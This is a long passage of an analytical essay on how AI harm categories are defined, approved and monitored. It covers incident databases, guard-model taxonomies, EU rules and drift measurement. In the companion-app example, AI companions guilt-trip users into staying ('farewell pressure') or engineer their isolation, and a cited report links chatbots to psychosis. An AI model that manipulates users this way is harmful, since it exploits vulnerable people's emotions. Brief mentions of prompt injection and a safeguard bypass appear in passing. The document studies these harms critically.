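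CSET's first edition, from 2021, covered 100 incidents. Psychological harm was the second most common type, with 18 incidents, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. The second edition dropped it as a named category. Hoffmann and Frase say they chose intangible harms that were frequent, interested policymakers and were fairly easy to assess. Psychological harm had been frequent, but it is hard to assess because news stories seldom contain enough detail to show how much someone suffered. That difficulty was probably one reason it was dropped.

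The general framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests ten categories of harm, includes "Other" for harms that fit none of them, and lets users add more. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that used ten categories based on CSET's work. The tool asks a language model to read the reports on each incident and identify the harms, then makes a second request to rate their severity. It became MIT's AI Incident Tracker.

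The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now has thirteen categories. The additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. None of these harms is new. Psychological harm was on CSET's first list, and the other two overlap with CSET's "detrimental content", which included misinformation and sexual abuse material. Separating those two makes sense, because a false election video and an image of child abuse have little in common. But the tracker can count one incident under several categories, so adding up the category totals would count some incidents more than once.

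It isn't clear who decided on the additions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says only that the three "were added for this tracker", and gives no name, date or reason. The company Arcola AI built and runs the classification system. The initiative's test in June 2026 still used ten harm types, so the change probably came later.

The tracker relabelled its old incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says the system has classified every incident in the database on the thirteen-category scale. The AI Incident Tracker (2025) had already rerun the whole dataset once, in June 2025, when it replaced a severity scale of 0 to 10 with one of 1 to 5. If the tool still makes two requests per incident, relabelling 1,600 incidents takes about 3,200 requests, which is far less work than having two people read every report.

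Relabelling lets researchers compare 2018 with 2026 under one definition, but it can't supply evidence that nobody collected. If a reporter in 2018 didn't ask how a victim felt, the model has nothing to rate. The tracker then records "Negligible", the same score it gives to a slight harm that someone reported. Psychological harm could therefore appear to rise simply because journalists had begun asking about it.

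### How well the tracker agrees with experts

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has published only thin evidence for its claim that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten incidents and rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each, making 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

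The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus ratings, and several of the eight models matched these at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. This comparison gives the models an advantage, because each reviewer's first ratings included personal slips, and the discussion probably removed some of them from the consensus. A third, equally able expert might also have agreed better with the consensus than the first two agreed with each other.

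The pilot also included rating each incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The researchers rewrote the instructions until one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level, but they measured the improvement on the same ten incidents. They acknowledge that they need to test the new instructions on other incidents, and plan a larger study before reclassifying the whole database.

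The pilot didn't test the three additions. Psychological and epistemic harm are probably among the harder categories, because a reader has to infer what happened in someone's mind. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says in *How is AI harming us?* that it hasn't completed a systematic validation study and that visitors should treat trends as indicative.

### AI welfare and the MIT repository

MIT's domain taxonomy comes from a related project that collects published lists of AI risks. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They tried to sort the risks into an existing taxonomy and changed it until all the relevant ones fit. The final taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

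One subdomain, "AI welfare and rights", covers the ethical treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. It appears in only two of the documents, or about 3%. The ten authors kept it because they argue that it deserves attention until people can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems. They openly state this judgement about how cautious to be, so readers who disagree know what to dispute.

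The category of harm to AI systems will probably stay almost empty in the AI Incident Database, which accepts only harm to people, property or the environment. An AI system's suffering wouldn't qualify, although someone might report damage to the system as damage to its owner's property. An empty category causes no problems in a database, but if an operator added the same category to a guard model, the model might start blocking users who insulted a chatbot.

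The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions of the repository, from August 2024 to December 2025, with the number of documents and risks added in each. It doesn't list changes to the categories, which appear in supplementary notes. Mylius counted 23 subdomains in April 2025, and the AI Incident Database still describes the taxonomy as having 23. Two charts with "MIT" in the heading may therefore use different category lists.

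Anyone can suggest a change through a public form, and the project's staff decide what to include. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people outside the project can apply the categories reliably.

### A common form and an edited list

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to standardise incident reports instead of choosing one taxonomy for every purpose. Its 2025 common reporting framework sets out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. It uses the definition from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), which covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Countries can collect comparable information while keeping their own laws about what happens after an incident is reported.

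The OECD also runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an entry from August, combines at least 12 hospitalisations and one death. Its AI-written explanation describes the chatbots' role as "indirect but pivotal". Although the OECD's definition of an incident is official, it warns readers not to report the monitor's information as its official view, so a case's inclusion in the monitor is not an official finding that it meets the definition.

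Software security has a single edited list of categories, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which describes more than 900 kinds of flaw. A separate list, CVE, assigns numbers to individual flaws. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains CWE. Anyone can submit a weakness. MITRE's staff check that it is in scope and that no existing entry covers it, work on the description with the submitter, and decide whether to publish it. In 2024 they added CWE-1427, for programs that let untrusted text change the instructions given to a language model.

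MITRE also arranges the same CWE entries into different "views" for software developers, hardware designers and researchers, so people who disagree about where a weakness belongs can still use the same number and definition. When MITRE retires an entry, it doesn't reuse its number, so old records keep their original meaning.

The AI Incident Database borrowed CVE's numbered records but has no equivalent of CWE. CWE works partly because people can often demonstrate a weakness on their own computers, and few would argue that it is harmless. One editor would find it harder to settle whether a chatbot had isolated someone or helped them leave a bad situation. Relying on one editor is also risky in practice. MITRE maintains CWE with American government funding, and in April 2025 its contract came within a day of expiring.

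### Counting and enforcing

Separate lists do little harm while people use them only for research, and researchers can ignore a bad category. But separate lists make totals hard to compare. The OECD monitor shows about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the gap must come from what each one collects, since the OECD's figure includes events that could have caused harm but didn't.

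Even a single taxonomy can produce different totals, depending on which incidents are counted. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 11 incidents of unequal treatment by sexual orientation or gender identity among all the incidents CSET labelled, but 7 among those that met CSET's definition of AI harm. Because the database keeps the original reports as well as the labels, researchers can fix some of these mismatches by rereading the reports and sorting them again under one definition.

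An enforcer can't wait for that. Sidhu and colleagues list the EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting a serious incident: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days otherwise. A company must know which category applies to know its deadline. A guard model has even less time, since it must pass or block the chatbot's next message. The five labels for the lonely user's case would help a researcher understand it, but the operator couldn't use them to decide whether to interrupt the conversation. An operator free to choose any list could also pick one without a category for psychological harm and truthfully report no cases in that category.

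## Who should approve a category that a machine proposed

Turning a newly noticed harm into a rule involves proposing a category, approving it and enforcing it. Under WHO's procedure, different people do each of these. Any doctor can propose a disease, WHO approves it on its committees' advice, and hospitals apply the code. Technology companies usually approve and enforce their own rules, although a moderator or a newspaper may have suggested them. A guard model like ProGuard could end up doing all three if a program blocks whatever the model labels unsafe, even when the model has just generated the category name.

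Most of the difficulty lies in approval. A proposal changes nothing until someone acts on it. An approved definition lets people check enforcement against it, and without one, users who appeal have no agreed wording to cite.

### Five possible approvers

A company's policy staff can read the conversations and change the model as well as the rule. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's Safeguards team writes Claude's usage policy. The team considers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to individual autonomy. Outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and mental health help it look for weaknesses in the policy. Before the 2024 American election, for example, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue helped the team work out when Claude might give outdated information, and Anthropic added a banner that directed users to a reliable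 source.

This team would probably consider "engineered isolation from friends" fairly, since it concerns both psychology and autonomy. But the same team also runs the classifiers, which can lead to an altered reply, a refusal, a warning or a closed account. Anthropic decides, with advice from the specialists. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that every risk taxonomy reflects the purposes and incentives of the institution that built it. It adds that company terms such as "safeguards" favour technical fixes over people's rights and remedies. For example, a better safeguard would not give someone who loses an account by mistake the appeal they need.

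An industry consortium can give many companies the same list. MLCommons, the source of most of Llama Guard 3's categories, also runs AILuminate, a benchmark that tests chatbots for twelve kinds of hazard. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) argues for using a public list because, if developers invent their own, nobody can compare their classifiers' results or cite a common definition. But the classifier it describes has only seven categories, two of which go beyond the MLCommons standard. It also merges hate with defamation, so nobody can directly compare its results on hate with Llama Guard 3's.

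*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that an MLCommons working group chose the benchmark's hazards by consensus. Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers. The MLCommons board balances universities, small companies and large ones, which leaves no obvious place for people who use chatbots or lose their accounts. Employees of Meta and Google helped write the paper, and the benchmark tests both companies' models. The group would have trouble agreeing on a category that embarrassed every company in it, though none of this proves that the list is biased.

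Groups that decide by consensus also tend to favour harms that are easy to measure. When experts studied whether to add bias, they narrowed it to stereotypes about men and women in English, which they could measure by comparing replies to pairs of prompts. AILuminate's first version tests one prompt and one reply at a time, so it couldn't detect the lonely user's gradual isolation. Other lists have similar gaps. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audits 17 safety taxonomies, including those of MLCommons, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. Llama Guard's definition of self-harm, for example, covers replies that encourage it but not a child telling the chatbot about it.

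A legislature can bind every company, including those that profit from the harm. Voters can replace its members, and courts can review its laws. Legislatures are usually slow, but a government that acts quickly may skip the steps that make its decisions legitimate. Domino and Weedon describe a US export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to its new models soon after their release in June 2026. Officials cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, which Anthropic disputed. The government gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and it later lifted the restrictions.

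The fourth candidate is the deployer, the business that puts a model into its own service. A school and a companion app have different users, so they have good reason to use different lists. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) says that its guard model's taxonomy represents one deployment policy and makes no claim about harm in general. Some of its categories, such as politics and religion, are matters of judgement. The accompanying software discards any instructions the deployer adds, so a deployer that disagrees is supposed to relabel the data and retrain the model, which few small businesses could do.

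Writing the rules into a general-purpose model's instructions is easier, but it gives the deployer less control than it seems to. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the model is supposed to follow such rules only if they agree with higher-priority instructions, and concludes that the method is too unstable to use alone. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that a small change in a policy's wording can change decisions about identical content. It proposes storing past cases with their labels and deciding each new case by a vote among sufficiently similar ones. Staff change the policy by changing the stored labels. A deployer could then show a user which earlier decisions had counted against them, although somebody would still have to defend those decisions. A deployer may also be the business that would lose the most from a new category.

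The last candidate is the model itself, working within preset rules. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) shows that a model can do much of the drafting. The system it describes takes a short description of a subject, searches the web, extracts rules and organises them into a policy. In several subjects, moderation models performed about as well with these policies as with sections written by experts. But the test measured agreement with labels that people had already chosen, so it shows that a model can write a useful definition of a recognised harm, but not that it can decide whether something new should count as one.

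A company could try to make that decision with numerical conditions, such as letting the model approve any category that appears in at least 1,000 conversations, has a kappa above 0.6 and overlaps little with existing categories. The category "Encourages adults to leave a strict religious community" could meet all three, and reviewers would still disagree about whether it was a harm.

### Why a classifier should not approve its own category

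Numerical conditions might improve, and a model might come to make better value judgements than the company's staff. The case against self-approval doesn't depend on how good its judgements are:

1. Enforcing a harm category restricts people.
2. People under a restriction deserve a reason for it, and someone who must answer for that reason.
3. Whoever approves the category decides that the reason is good enough.
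4. A classifier cannot answer for such a decision.
5. So a classifier should not be the sole approver of a category that someone will enforce.

The argument applies to restrictions, such as blocking an answer, closing an account or charging for a refused request. Because counting conversations restricts nobody, a classifier could still name categories for research under the argument, as long as nobody uses the labels for anything else.

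A company's duty to give its customers reasons should grow with what they lose. Some people would say that a private company owes them no reasons, and perhaps a small forum can choose its members much as a host chooses guests. That view is harder to accept when someone loses years of work stored in an account, or a service they need for their job.

The person who approves a category has to be answerable, as well as the person who applies it. Someone hearing an appeal normally asks whether the case fits the definition, which doesn't help a user who has been correctly labelled under a bad category. That user needs to reach whoever decided to adopt the category.

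Classifiers can generate explanations, and Claude's assessments of its own conversations include one for every case, but being accountable for a decision requires more than explaining it. A person who approves a bad category can be questioned about it, reverse the decision, and lose a job or a lawsuit over it. A classifier has nothing comparable at stake, and nobody can require it to compensate affected users.

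If no one at the company has judged a category that the classifier proposed, the staff can't give an injured user a considered reason for it. They can only repeat the model's explanation or think of a reason afterwards. The best counterargument is that the company still answers for its classifier, much as a carmaker answers for faulty brakes. The user could then sue the company, but would receive compensation rather than a considered reason.

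The reply does show that the argument has a limit. A manager could decide in advance that the classifier may slow down, for up to three days, any account that sends thousands of near-identical messages, even if the messages fit no listed category. The manager would have accepted a reason for the restriction and could defend it. So the argument is compatible with letting a classifier fill in a narrow, temporary category whose purpose a person has already approved, but not with giving it advance permission to restrict people for any harm it may later identify.

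### Speed, volume and rubber stamps

Attackers can change their methods in an afternoon, while a committee may need weeks to meet. But many urgent cases don't need a new category. Most of what Anthropic reported finding with Clio, for example, was new ways of breaking existing rules, and staff can update a detector for those without changing the list of categories. For the rest, a company could keep an emergency category in reserve, as the WHO does with its codes for new diseases. The classifier could use it to withhold certain replies for 72 hours, after which the block would end unless a named person renewed it. Some innocent users would lose replies, so the classifier should not be able to use this category to close accounts.

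A classifier could also produce more proposals than people can read. Suppose it suggests 5,000 names a day. Software merges the near-duplicates and sets aside names that appear in fewer than 100 conversations, which leaves 30 a day. If each review takes four hours, the company needs 15 full-time reviewers. If staff want to enforce only two of the 30, one reviewer is enough, and the other 28 can remain labels with no effect until someone reviews them.

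This filtering can exclude a rare but grave harm, which may appear in only five conversations. Reviewers should therefore read a random sample of what the software set aside. There will also be pressure to skip reviews altogether, and some of the human checkpoints in *AIR-BENCH Live* are already optional.

Models can save reviewers time by drafting definitions. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a method that builds a list of harms from social media posts and requires each definition to cover the cause, the effect on the user and the boundary with neighbouring categories. A reviewer could check such a draft much faster than write one. However, a polished draft may make reviewers less likely to question whether the category should exist.

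Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Reviewers who rely on a classifier's proposals might similarly stop looking for harms it never proposes.

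Experienced reviewers are better at rejecting a machine's wrong suggestions, but they still often accept them. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%. Reviewers of a new harm category may be even easier to sway, because they often have no right answer to check against, while doctors can later confirm whether they read a mammogram correctly.

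This is the most serious of the three objections because it undermines the reason for having a human approver. A person who signs every proposal without reading it gives the user somebody to blame, but no considered reason for the decision. That doesn't make a classifier more answerable, though, and a company can measure the problem. Each month it could give plausible names to 20 groups of unrelated conversations and mix these bad proposals in with the real ones. If reviewers accepted 12 of the bad proposals, their approval of the real ones would mean little. Reviewers could also read the conversations and write their own description before seeing the proposed name.

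### What European law covers in 2026

The European Union has several procedures for new harms, but none deals directly with a label coined by a classifier.

| Rule | Who decides | Possible effect on a classifier's new label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, list of high-risk uses | European Commission, within set limits | The harm could count as evidence for adding a use |
| AI Act, list of banned practices | Parliament and Council | The harm could lead to a new ban, which companies might use classifiers to obey |
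| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The model's provider, which reports to the Commission's AI Office | The provider may have to examine the harm as a risk |
| Digital Services Act | The platform, under official supervision | Users may be entitled to notice, reasons and an appeal |

The AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk uses of AI. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without new legislation if it falls within one of the Act's eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), technological novelty or public concern isn't enough to justify an addition. Only Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can add a ban.

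The Commission must review both lists every year, and this was its first report. It consulted the member states, most of which saw no need for new bans. It also received 547 responses to a public consultation, and slightly more than 10% proposed new bans. The Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. It also examined 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor, dated between January 2024 and May 2025.

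Several respondents to the public consultation had raised AI systems that generate nude images, and many of the incidents involved sexual images of real people, including children. The Act already banned some harmful manipulation, but the Commission concluded that this ban didn't cover the images because the systems weren't manipulating the victims into doing anything. A model sorting these cases might still have classified them as "manipulation" because the software manipulates pictures.

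Lawmakers were already acting when the report came out in May 2026. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the EU's ban on these apps to worldwide outrage over sexualised images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Members of Parliament had sought a ban in March, and the final law is dated 8 July. The ban took effect on 2 December, almost nine years after Reddit extended its own rule to faked images.

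The delay gave the public a much more careful definition. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows them in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Changing the background of an existing nude photograph doesn't count, but making the photograph more explicit does. A company breaks the rule if it offers a system for making such material, or if the system could foreseeably produce it and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by making such material on purpose.

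The law also gives reasons for its limits on free expression and business. The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement reports that Michael McNamara, one of the members who led Parliament's work on the law, publicly defended the ban because the apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women". This comes close to what the argument about answerability requires. The law lists content classification as a possible safeguard, so a company may use a classifier to comply, but legislators defined the category.

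The Code of Practice applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models who choose to sign it. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must examine a fixed list of large-scale risks and look for others, using sources such as incident databases, user feedback and interviews with vulnerable groups. When a provider updates its safety framework, it must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the full updated version within five business days. A classifier's proposal could draw attention to an unlisted risk. But the record covers changes to the framework, not necessarily to the classifier's categories, so the classifier could gain a category without any entry in that record.

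The fixed list already influences how researchers test classifiers. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for detecting harm across 11 categories. Three of the categories come from the Code: weapons capable of mass harm, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers who want good scores have a reason to cover those three, even though nobody has formally approved them for blocking users.

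The Digital Services Act comes closest to protecting people affected by a new label. Article 14 requires online services to explain their content restrictions in their terms, tell users about significant changes, and apply the restrictions with regard to users' rights. Article 17 requires a service that hosts users' content to give a reason when it removes a post or suspends an account, and to state which term it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Larger platforms must also offer an appeal that software doesn't decide alone.

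These rules require notice and reasons, but not approval by any particular person. A platform whose terms already ban "manipulative content" could interpret that ban to cover "engineered isolation" without announcing it. The Act mainly addresses services that carry or store what users post, so it is less clear how far it covers a private conversation with a company's own chatbot.

### A companion chatbot that pressures users to stay

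A company could choose who must approve a label based on what the label will trigger. Sending every proposal to a single committee would be simpler but would delay harmless research. Letting staff approve everything and relying on appeals would be faster, but users would then have to contest any mistakes.

Suppose a company runs an app on which people create and share AI companions. When a user says they have to go to bed, some companions reply that they will be lonely or were just about to reveal a secret. A classifier detects the pattern and proposes the category "farewell pressure".

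| What the label triggers | Required approver | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | One named employee | A draft definition; the label expires after 90 days |
| Replacing the companion's reply | Policy staff | Boundary cases, agreement among labellers and a measured error rate |
| Suspending a companion or an account | Policy staff and an outside panel that can refuse | Evidence of injury, a published definition, notice and an appeal |
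| A ban across the industry | Legislature | Public evidence and debate, with review by courts |

An analyst approves the category for counting and defines it as the companion using guilt, distress or a teasing promise to keep a user who has said they are leaving. The classifier finds 40,000 cases in a month. The analyst checks a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, because the count may include ordinary remarks such as "I'll miss you".

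The product team then wants to replace these replies with a simple goodbye, so the proposal goes to the policy staff. While writing boundary cases, the staff realise that a user who says goodbye may be planning suicide. A companion should urge this person to stay and call for help, and replacing that reply could be fatal. The staff exclude such cases from the definition and test them separately before approving the change.

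The company also earns more when people stay longer, so its staff have a reason to reject the category or define it too narrowly. The argument about answerability mainly concerns wrongful approval, but here wrongful rejection may be the greater danger. Staff should therefore have to record why they reject a proposal, and the outside panel should be able to reopen the proposal.

Some creators have written companions specifically to keep users online, and the company now wants to suspend them. This would affect the creators, and it could also hurt the users it was meant to protect, since some are attached to their companions. *Move Fast and Mend Things* found grief over discontinued AI companions among the harms that people described on social media, a harm missing from the MIT taxonomy it used for comparison. The panel, which ought to include a clinician and someone who uses companions, might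 reasonably reject the suspension and tell the company to edit the companions' instructions instead.

A company could evade the procedure by calling a suspension something milder, such as "reduced availability". Each approval should therefore list the exact actions it allows, and the software should reject any others. The panel would also need its own budget and access to conversations the company hadn't selected for it.

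If the company removes farewell pressure, it may lose users to rivals that keep it, which is a good reason for a law. In its first annual review, the European Commission flagged AI companions and addictive design for monitoring and said the worst cases may already fall under the AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation. The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates that duty to 2 August. But someone can know that a companion is software and still feel guilty about leaving it.

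The quicker route, adding a high-risk use, is probably unavailable for most companions. Those that recognise emotions may already count as high-risk, but the others don't seem to fit any of the eight areas, and the Commission can't add an area by itself. It doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028.

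## Detecting drift after a category is approved

Suppose a company approves "engineered isolation", and its classifier finds 1,000 cases in January and 1,300 in June. The chatbot may have become worse, the company may have gained lonelier users, people may have found new words for isolation, reviewers may have become stricter, or someone may have reworded the definition in April. People use "drift" for all of these, although each calls for a different response.

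| What changed | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The content arriving | A companion app becomes a customer and sends in many more conversations with lonely users | Compare the mix of topics and wording with an earlier month |
| What correctly counts as harmful (concept drift) | Users start to call dropping all their friends "spring cleaning", so a chatbot that recommends spring cleaning may now be isolating someone | Have people label a fresh sample every month, and check whether familiar wording now gets a different label |
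| How labellers or models apply an unchanged definition | Once the worst cases have gone, reviewers begin to flag "you can always talk to me" | Mix old cases with settled labels into the current work |
| The taxonomy | Staff reword the definition, or merge the category with "manipulation" | Label the same cases under the old and new versions |

Each method keeps something constant. If reviewers label an old conversation differently under the same definition, the reason can't be the content, which hasn't changed. A company that updates its classifier, rewords a definition and signs a large customer in the same week will struggle to tell which one changed the count, unless it has kept some old cases and the old wording for comparison.

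### Relabelling the same cases

Reynolds defines taxonomy drift as the proportion of a fixed set of cases that changes category when someone revises the taxonomy or the labelling instructions without meaning to change what the categories cover. Suppose staff label 1,000 stored conversations under the old wording, then again under wording they consider clearer. If 70 change category, taxonomy drift is 7%.

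Drift has to be measured on a fixed set of cases. If a chatbot gives a different reply after an update, Reynolds counts that as a change in the chatbot's behaviour rather than drift, and it calls for new tests of the chatbot. Intended changes aren't drift either, so calls that enter the category because the company deliberately extended "engineered isolation" to voice calls don't count. But staff could look at the 70 changes and decide that they had intended all of them, so they should write down which kinds of case they expect to change label before anyone relabels anything.

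A drift of 7%, or 70 changed labels in 1,000 conversations, is hard to interpret without two more numbers. The first is how many labels change when the same people apply the same wording twice. If 50 do, the new wording probably explains only a small part of the 70 changes. The second is how many labels could plausibly have changed. If 800 of the conversations are plainly harmless and none of their labels changed, the 70 changes amount to 35% of the remaining 200. Reynolds has not yet applied the measure to a real revision, so that work has no result to compare with 7%.

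Health statisticians have relabelled fixed cases for much longer. The United States began coding deaths under the ICD's tenth revision, ICD-10, in 1999. To find out how the change would affect the figures, government statisticians took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, explain how this double coding produces a comparability ratio for each cause of death:

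$$\text{comparability ratio} = \frac{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10}}{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-9}}$$

For influenza and pneumonia together, the ratio was 0.698. When coders classified the same death certificates under both systems, they assigned about 698 deaths to these illnesses under ICD-10 for every 1,000 under ICD-9.

The fall came mainly from a change in the rule for choosing between labels. A death certificate often lists several conditions, and coders must pick one as the underlying cause. Pneumonia often follows another illness, and ICD-10 treats it as a consequence of a much wider range of conditions than ICD-9 did. If a certificate lists both a stroke and pneumonia, coders are now more likely to choose the stroke. A safety classifier that allows one label per conversation also has a rule like this, even if nobody has written it down. If "engineered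 isolation" takes priority over "manipulation", the manipulation count will fall as soon as the new category takes effect, even if the definition of manipulation stays the same.

CDC, the American public health agency, advises multiplying the 1998 death rate by the ratio before comparing it with the 1999 rate. Suppose the rate for pneumonia and influenza was 30 per 100,000 in 1998 and 21 in 1999. The adjusted 1998 rate would be 30 × 0.698, or about 21, so the apparent 30% fall would not be real. CDC also warns that a ratio for the whole population may not suit one age group or sex, because different groups die of different things. For the same reason, a company shouldn't use a ratio from its general assistant to correct the counts from a companion app.

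A comparability ratio shows only the net change. If 35 conversations leave "engineered isolation" and 35 others enter it, the ratio is exactly 1, but taxonomy drift across the 1,000 cases is 7%. The company needs the ratio to draw an accurate trend line and the drift figure to know how many conversations it would now treat differently, which matters more to the people in them.

Double coding depends on keeping the original material. Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* describes a complete file of 2,318,212 deaths, in which 21,290 records have no usable ICD-10 codes, partly because the original input files were lost. The statisticians left those records in so that researchers could check whether they differed from the rest. A company that deletes conversations after a month can't relabel last year's. It could keep a small set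 that users have agreed to share, or write artificial conversations, though artificial ones may lack the difficult cases whose labels tend to change.

Miniño and Anderson also warn against comparing lists that group causes differently. An older list of 72 causes combines accidents with adverse effects, such as complications of medical care, while a newer list of 113 separates them. Dividing one total by the other would mix the effect of the new codes with the effect of the new grouping. The MIT tracker, which went from ten harm categories to thirteen, could include ratios for the original ten if each ratio compared the same grouping of harms.

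### Signs that a category is missing

Relabelling old cases can't reveal a harm that the old cases don't contain. To find such a harm, an operator has to track how the classifier labels new cases. If the taxonomy has a residual category, cases of a new harm may collect there. Otherwise, the classifier has to put them in the closest listed category, however poor the fit.

You, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-classifier*, describe ways to watch for both. The authors work at Google, and their method applies to any system that uses a language model to sort text. One tool is a control chart, which tracks a category's share of the total and raises an alert when the share leaves its normal range. If the usual share is $p$ and the classifier labels $n$ cases a month, a common choice of range is:

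$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose "other" usually receives 2% of 10,000 flagged conversations a month. The chart's range then runs from about 1.6% to 2.4%, so a month at 3% deserves attention. With a million conversations, the range narrows to between 1.96% and 2.04%, and the chart would raise alerts over changes too small to matter. A large operator should therefore also decide how large a change must be before someone investigates it.

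A growing residual category is only a hint that the list of harms needs revising. The classifier may instead have become worse at recognising listed harms, or a new customer may have brought in unusual material. The hint is stronger if the system separates cases too vague to classify from clear but unlisted ones, as the ICD does.

The other signal is rising distance from a category's centre. The operator converts each conversation into an embedding and averages the embeddings from a stable period to find the centre. Each month it measures how far the new conversations are from that point. In the notation of You and colleagues, where $\mathbf{c}_j$ is the centre of category $j$ and $D_j^{(t)}$ is the set of cases assigned to it in month $t$, the average distance is:

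$$S_j(t) = \frac{1}{|D_j^{(t)}|}\sum_{d \in D_j^{(t)}} \text{distance}(\mathbf{e}_d, \mathbf{c}_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_d$ is the embedding of case $d$. Suppose the average distance for "manipulation" has been 0.30 for a year and then rises to 0.38. It may be that 80% of the conversations are still at 0.30 while the other 20% form a separate clump at 0.70. The clump might be the isolation cases, which the classifier has been labeling as manipulation because it had no better category. Or every conversation's distance may have increased slightly because users have adopted new slang. The average is the same in both cases, so the operator should look at the spread of distances and then read some of the conversations.

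You et al. also suggest periodically having a model sort a recent sample without the list, then looking for any topic that resembles none of the existing definitions. This is close to what Clio does. You et al. present all of these as sensible practice but report no results, so it is unclear how often the alerts would find a real gap. A harm worded much like an existing category would hardly raise the distance, and a harm that appears in one in 10,000 conversations wouldn't noticeably change any average.

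### A change that the overall measure missed

The evidence is better for drift within an existing category. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a classifier of toxic comments and retrains it when any of five kinds of monitor raises an alarm. One compares the overall wording of new comments with that of earlier ones, using short strings of characters. The others track attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, how much toxicity it predicts, and how many toxic comments it misses.

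In the main experiment, Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and then gave it comments from 2017. The table shows most of the results, with zero meaning no change.

| Monitor | Change | Alarm threshold | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall wording | 0.0775 | 0.30 | No |
| Share of comments that attack an identity | +0.0325 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Average identity-attack score | +0.0313 | 0.01 | Yes |
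| Classifier's uncertainty | +0.0065 | 0.03 | No |
| Average predicted toxicity | −0.0007 | 0.03 | No |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | +0.0123 | 0.005 | Yes |

Attacks on identity rose by about three percentage points, and the classifier missed more toxic comments, but the overall wording didn't change enough to trigger an alarm. The average predicted toxicity was almost unchanged too, so an operator who watched only the classifier's output would have seen nothing wrong. An increase in a rare harm is even harder to detect. If isolation went from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 3 in 10,000, three times as many users would suffer it, but the overall mix of words would look the same.

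The result also depends on the thresholds, which Xin and colleagues describe as operating choices. Their threshold for overall wording was very lenient. In a second experiment, they took a classifier trained on comments from Jigsaw and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to expose classifiers' mistakes. The change was drastic, but the wording measure reached only 0.2796, which was too low to raise an alarm. A threshold of 0.05 would have caught the change in both experiments. But it might also have raised alarms constantly, and it wouldn't have shown that the problem was attacks on identity, so separate monitors still seem worthwhile.

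The most important alarms relied on human labels. Annotators had already marked which comments attacked someone's identity, and nobody can count missed toxic comments without knowing which ones were toxic. A live service wouldn't have those labels for weeks, if ever. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews or disagreement between models in the meantime. For a newly approved category, the operator would probably have to pay people to label a sample every month.

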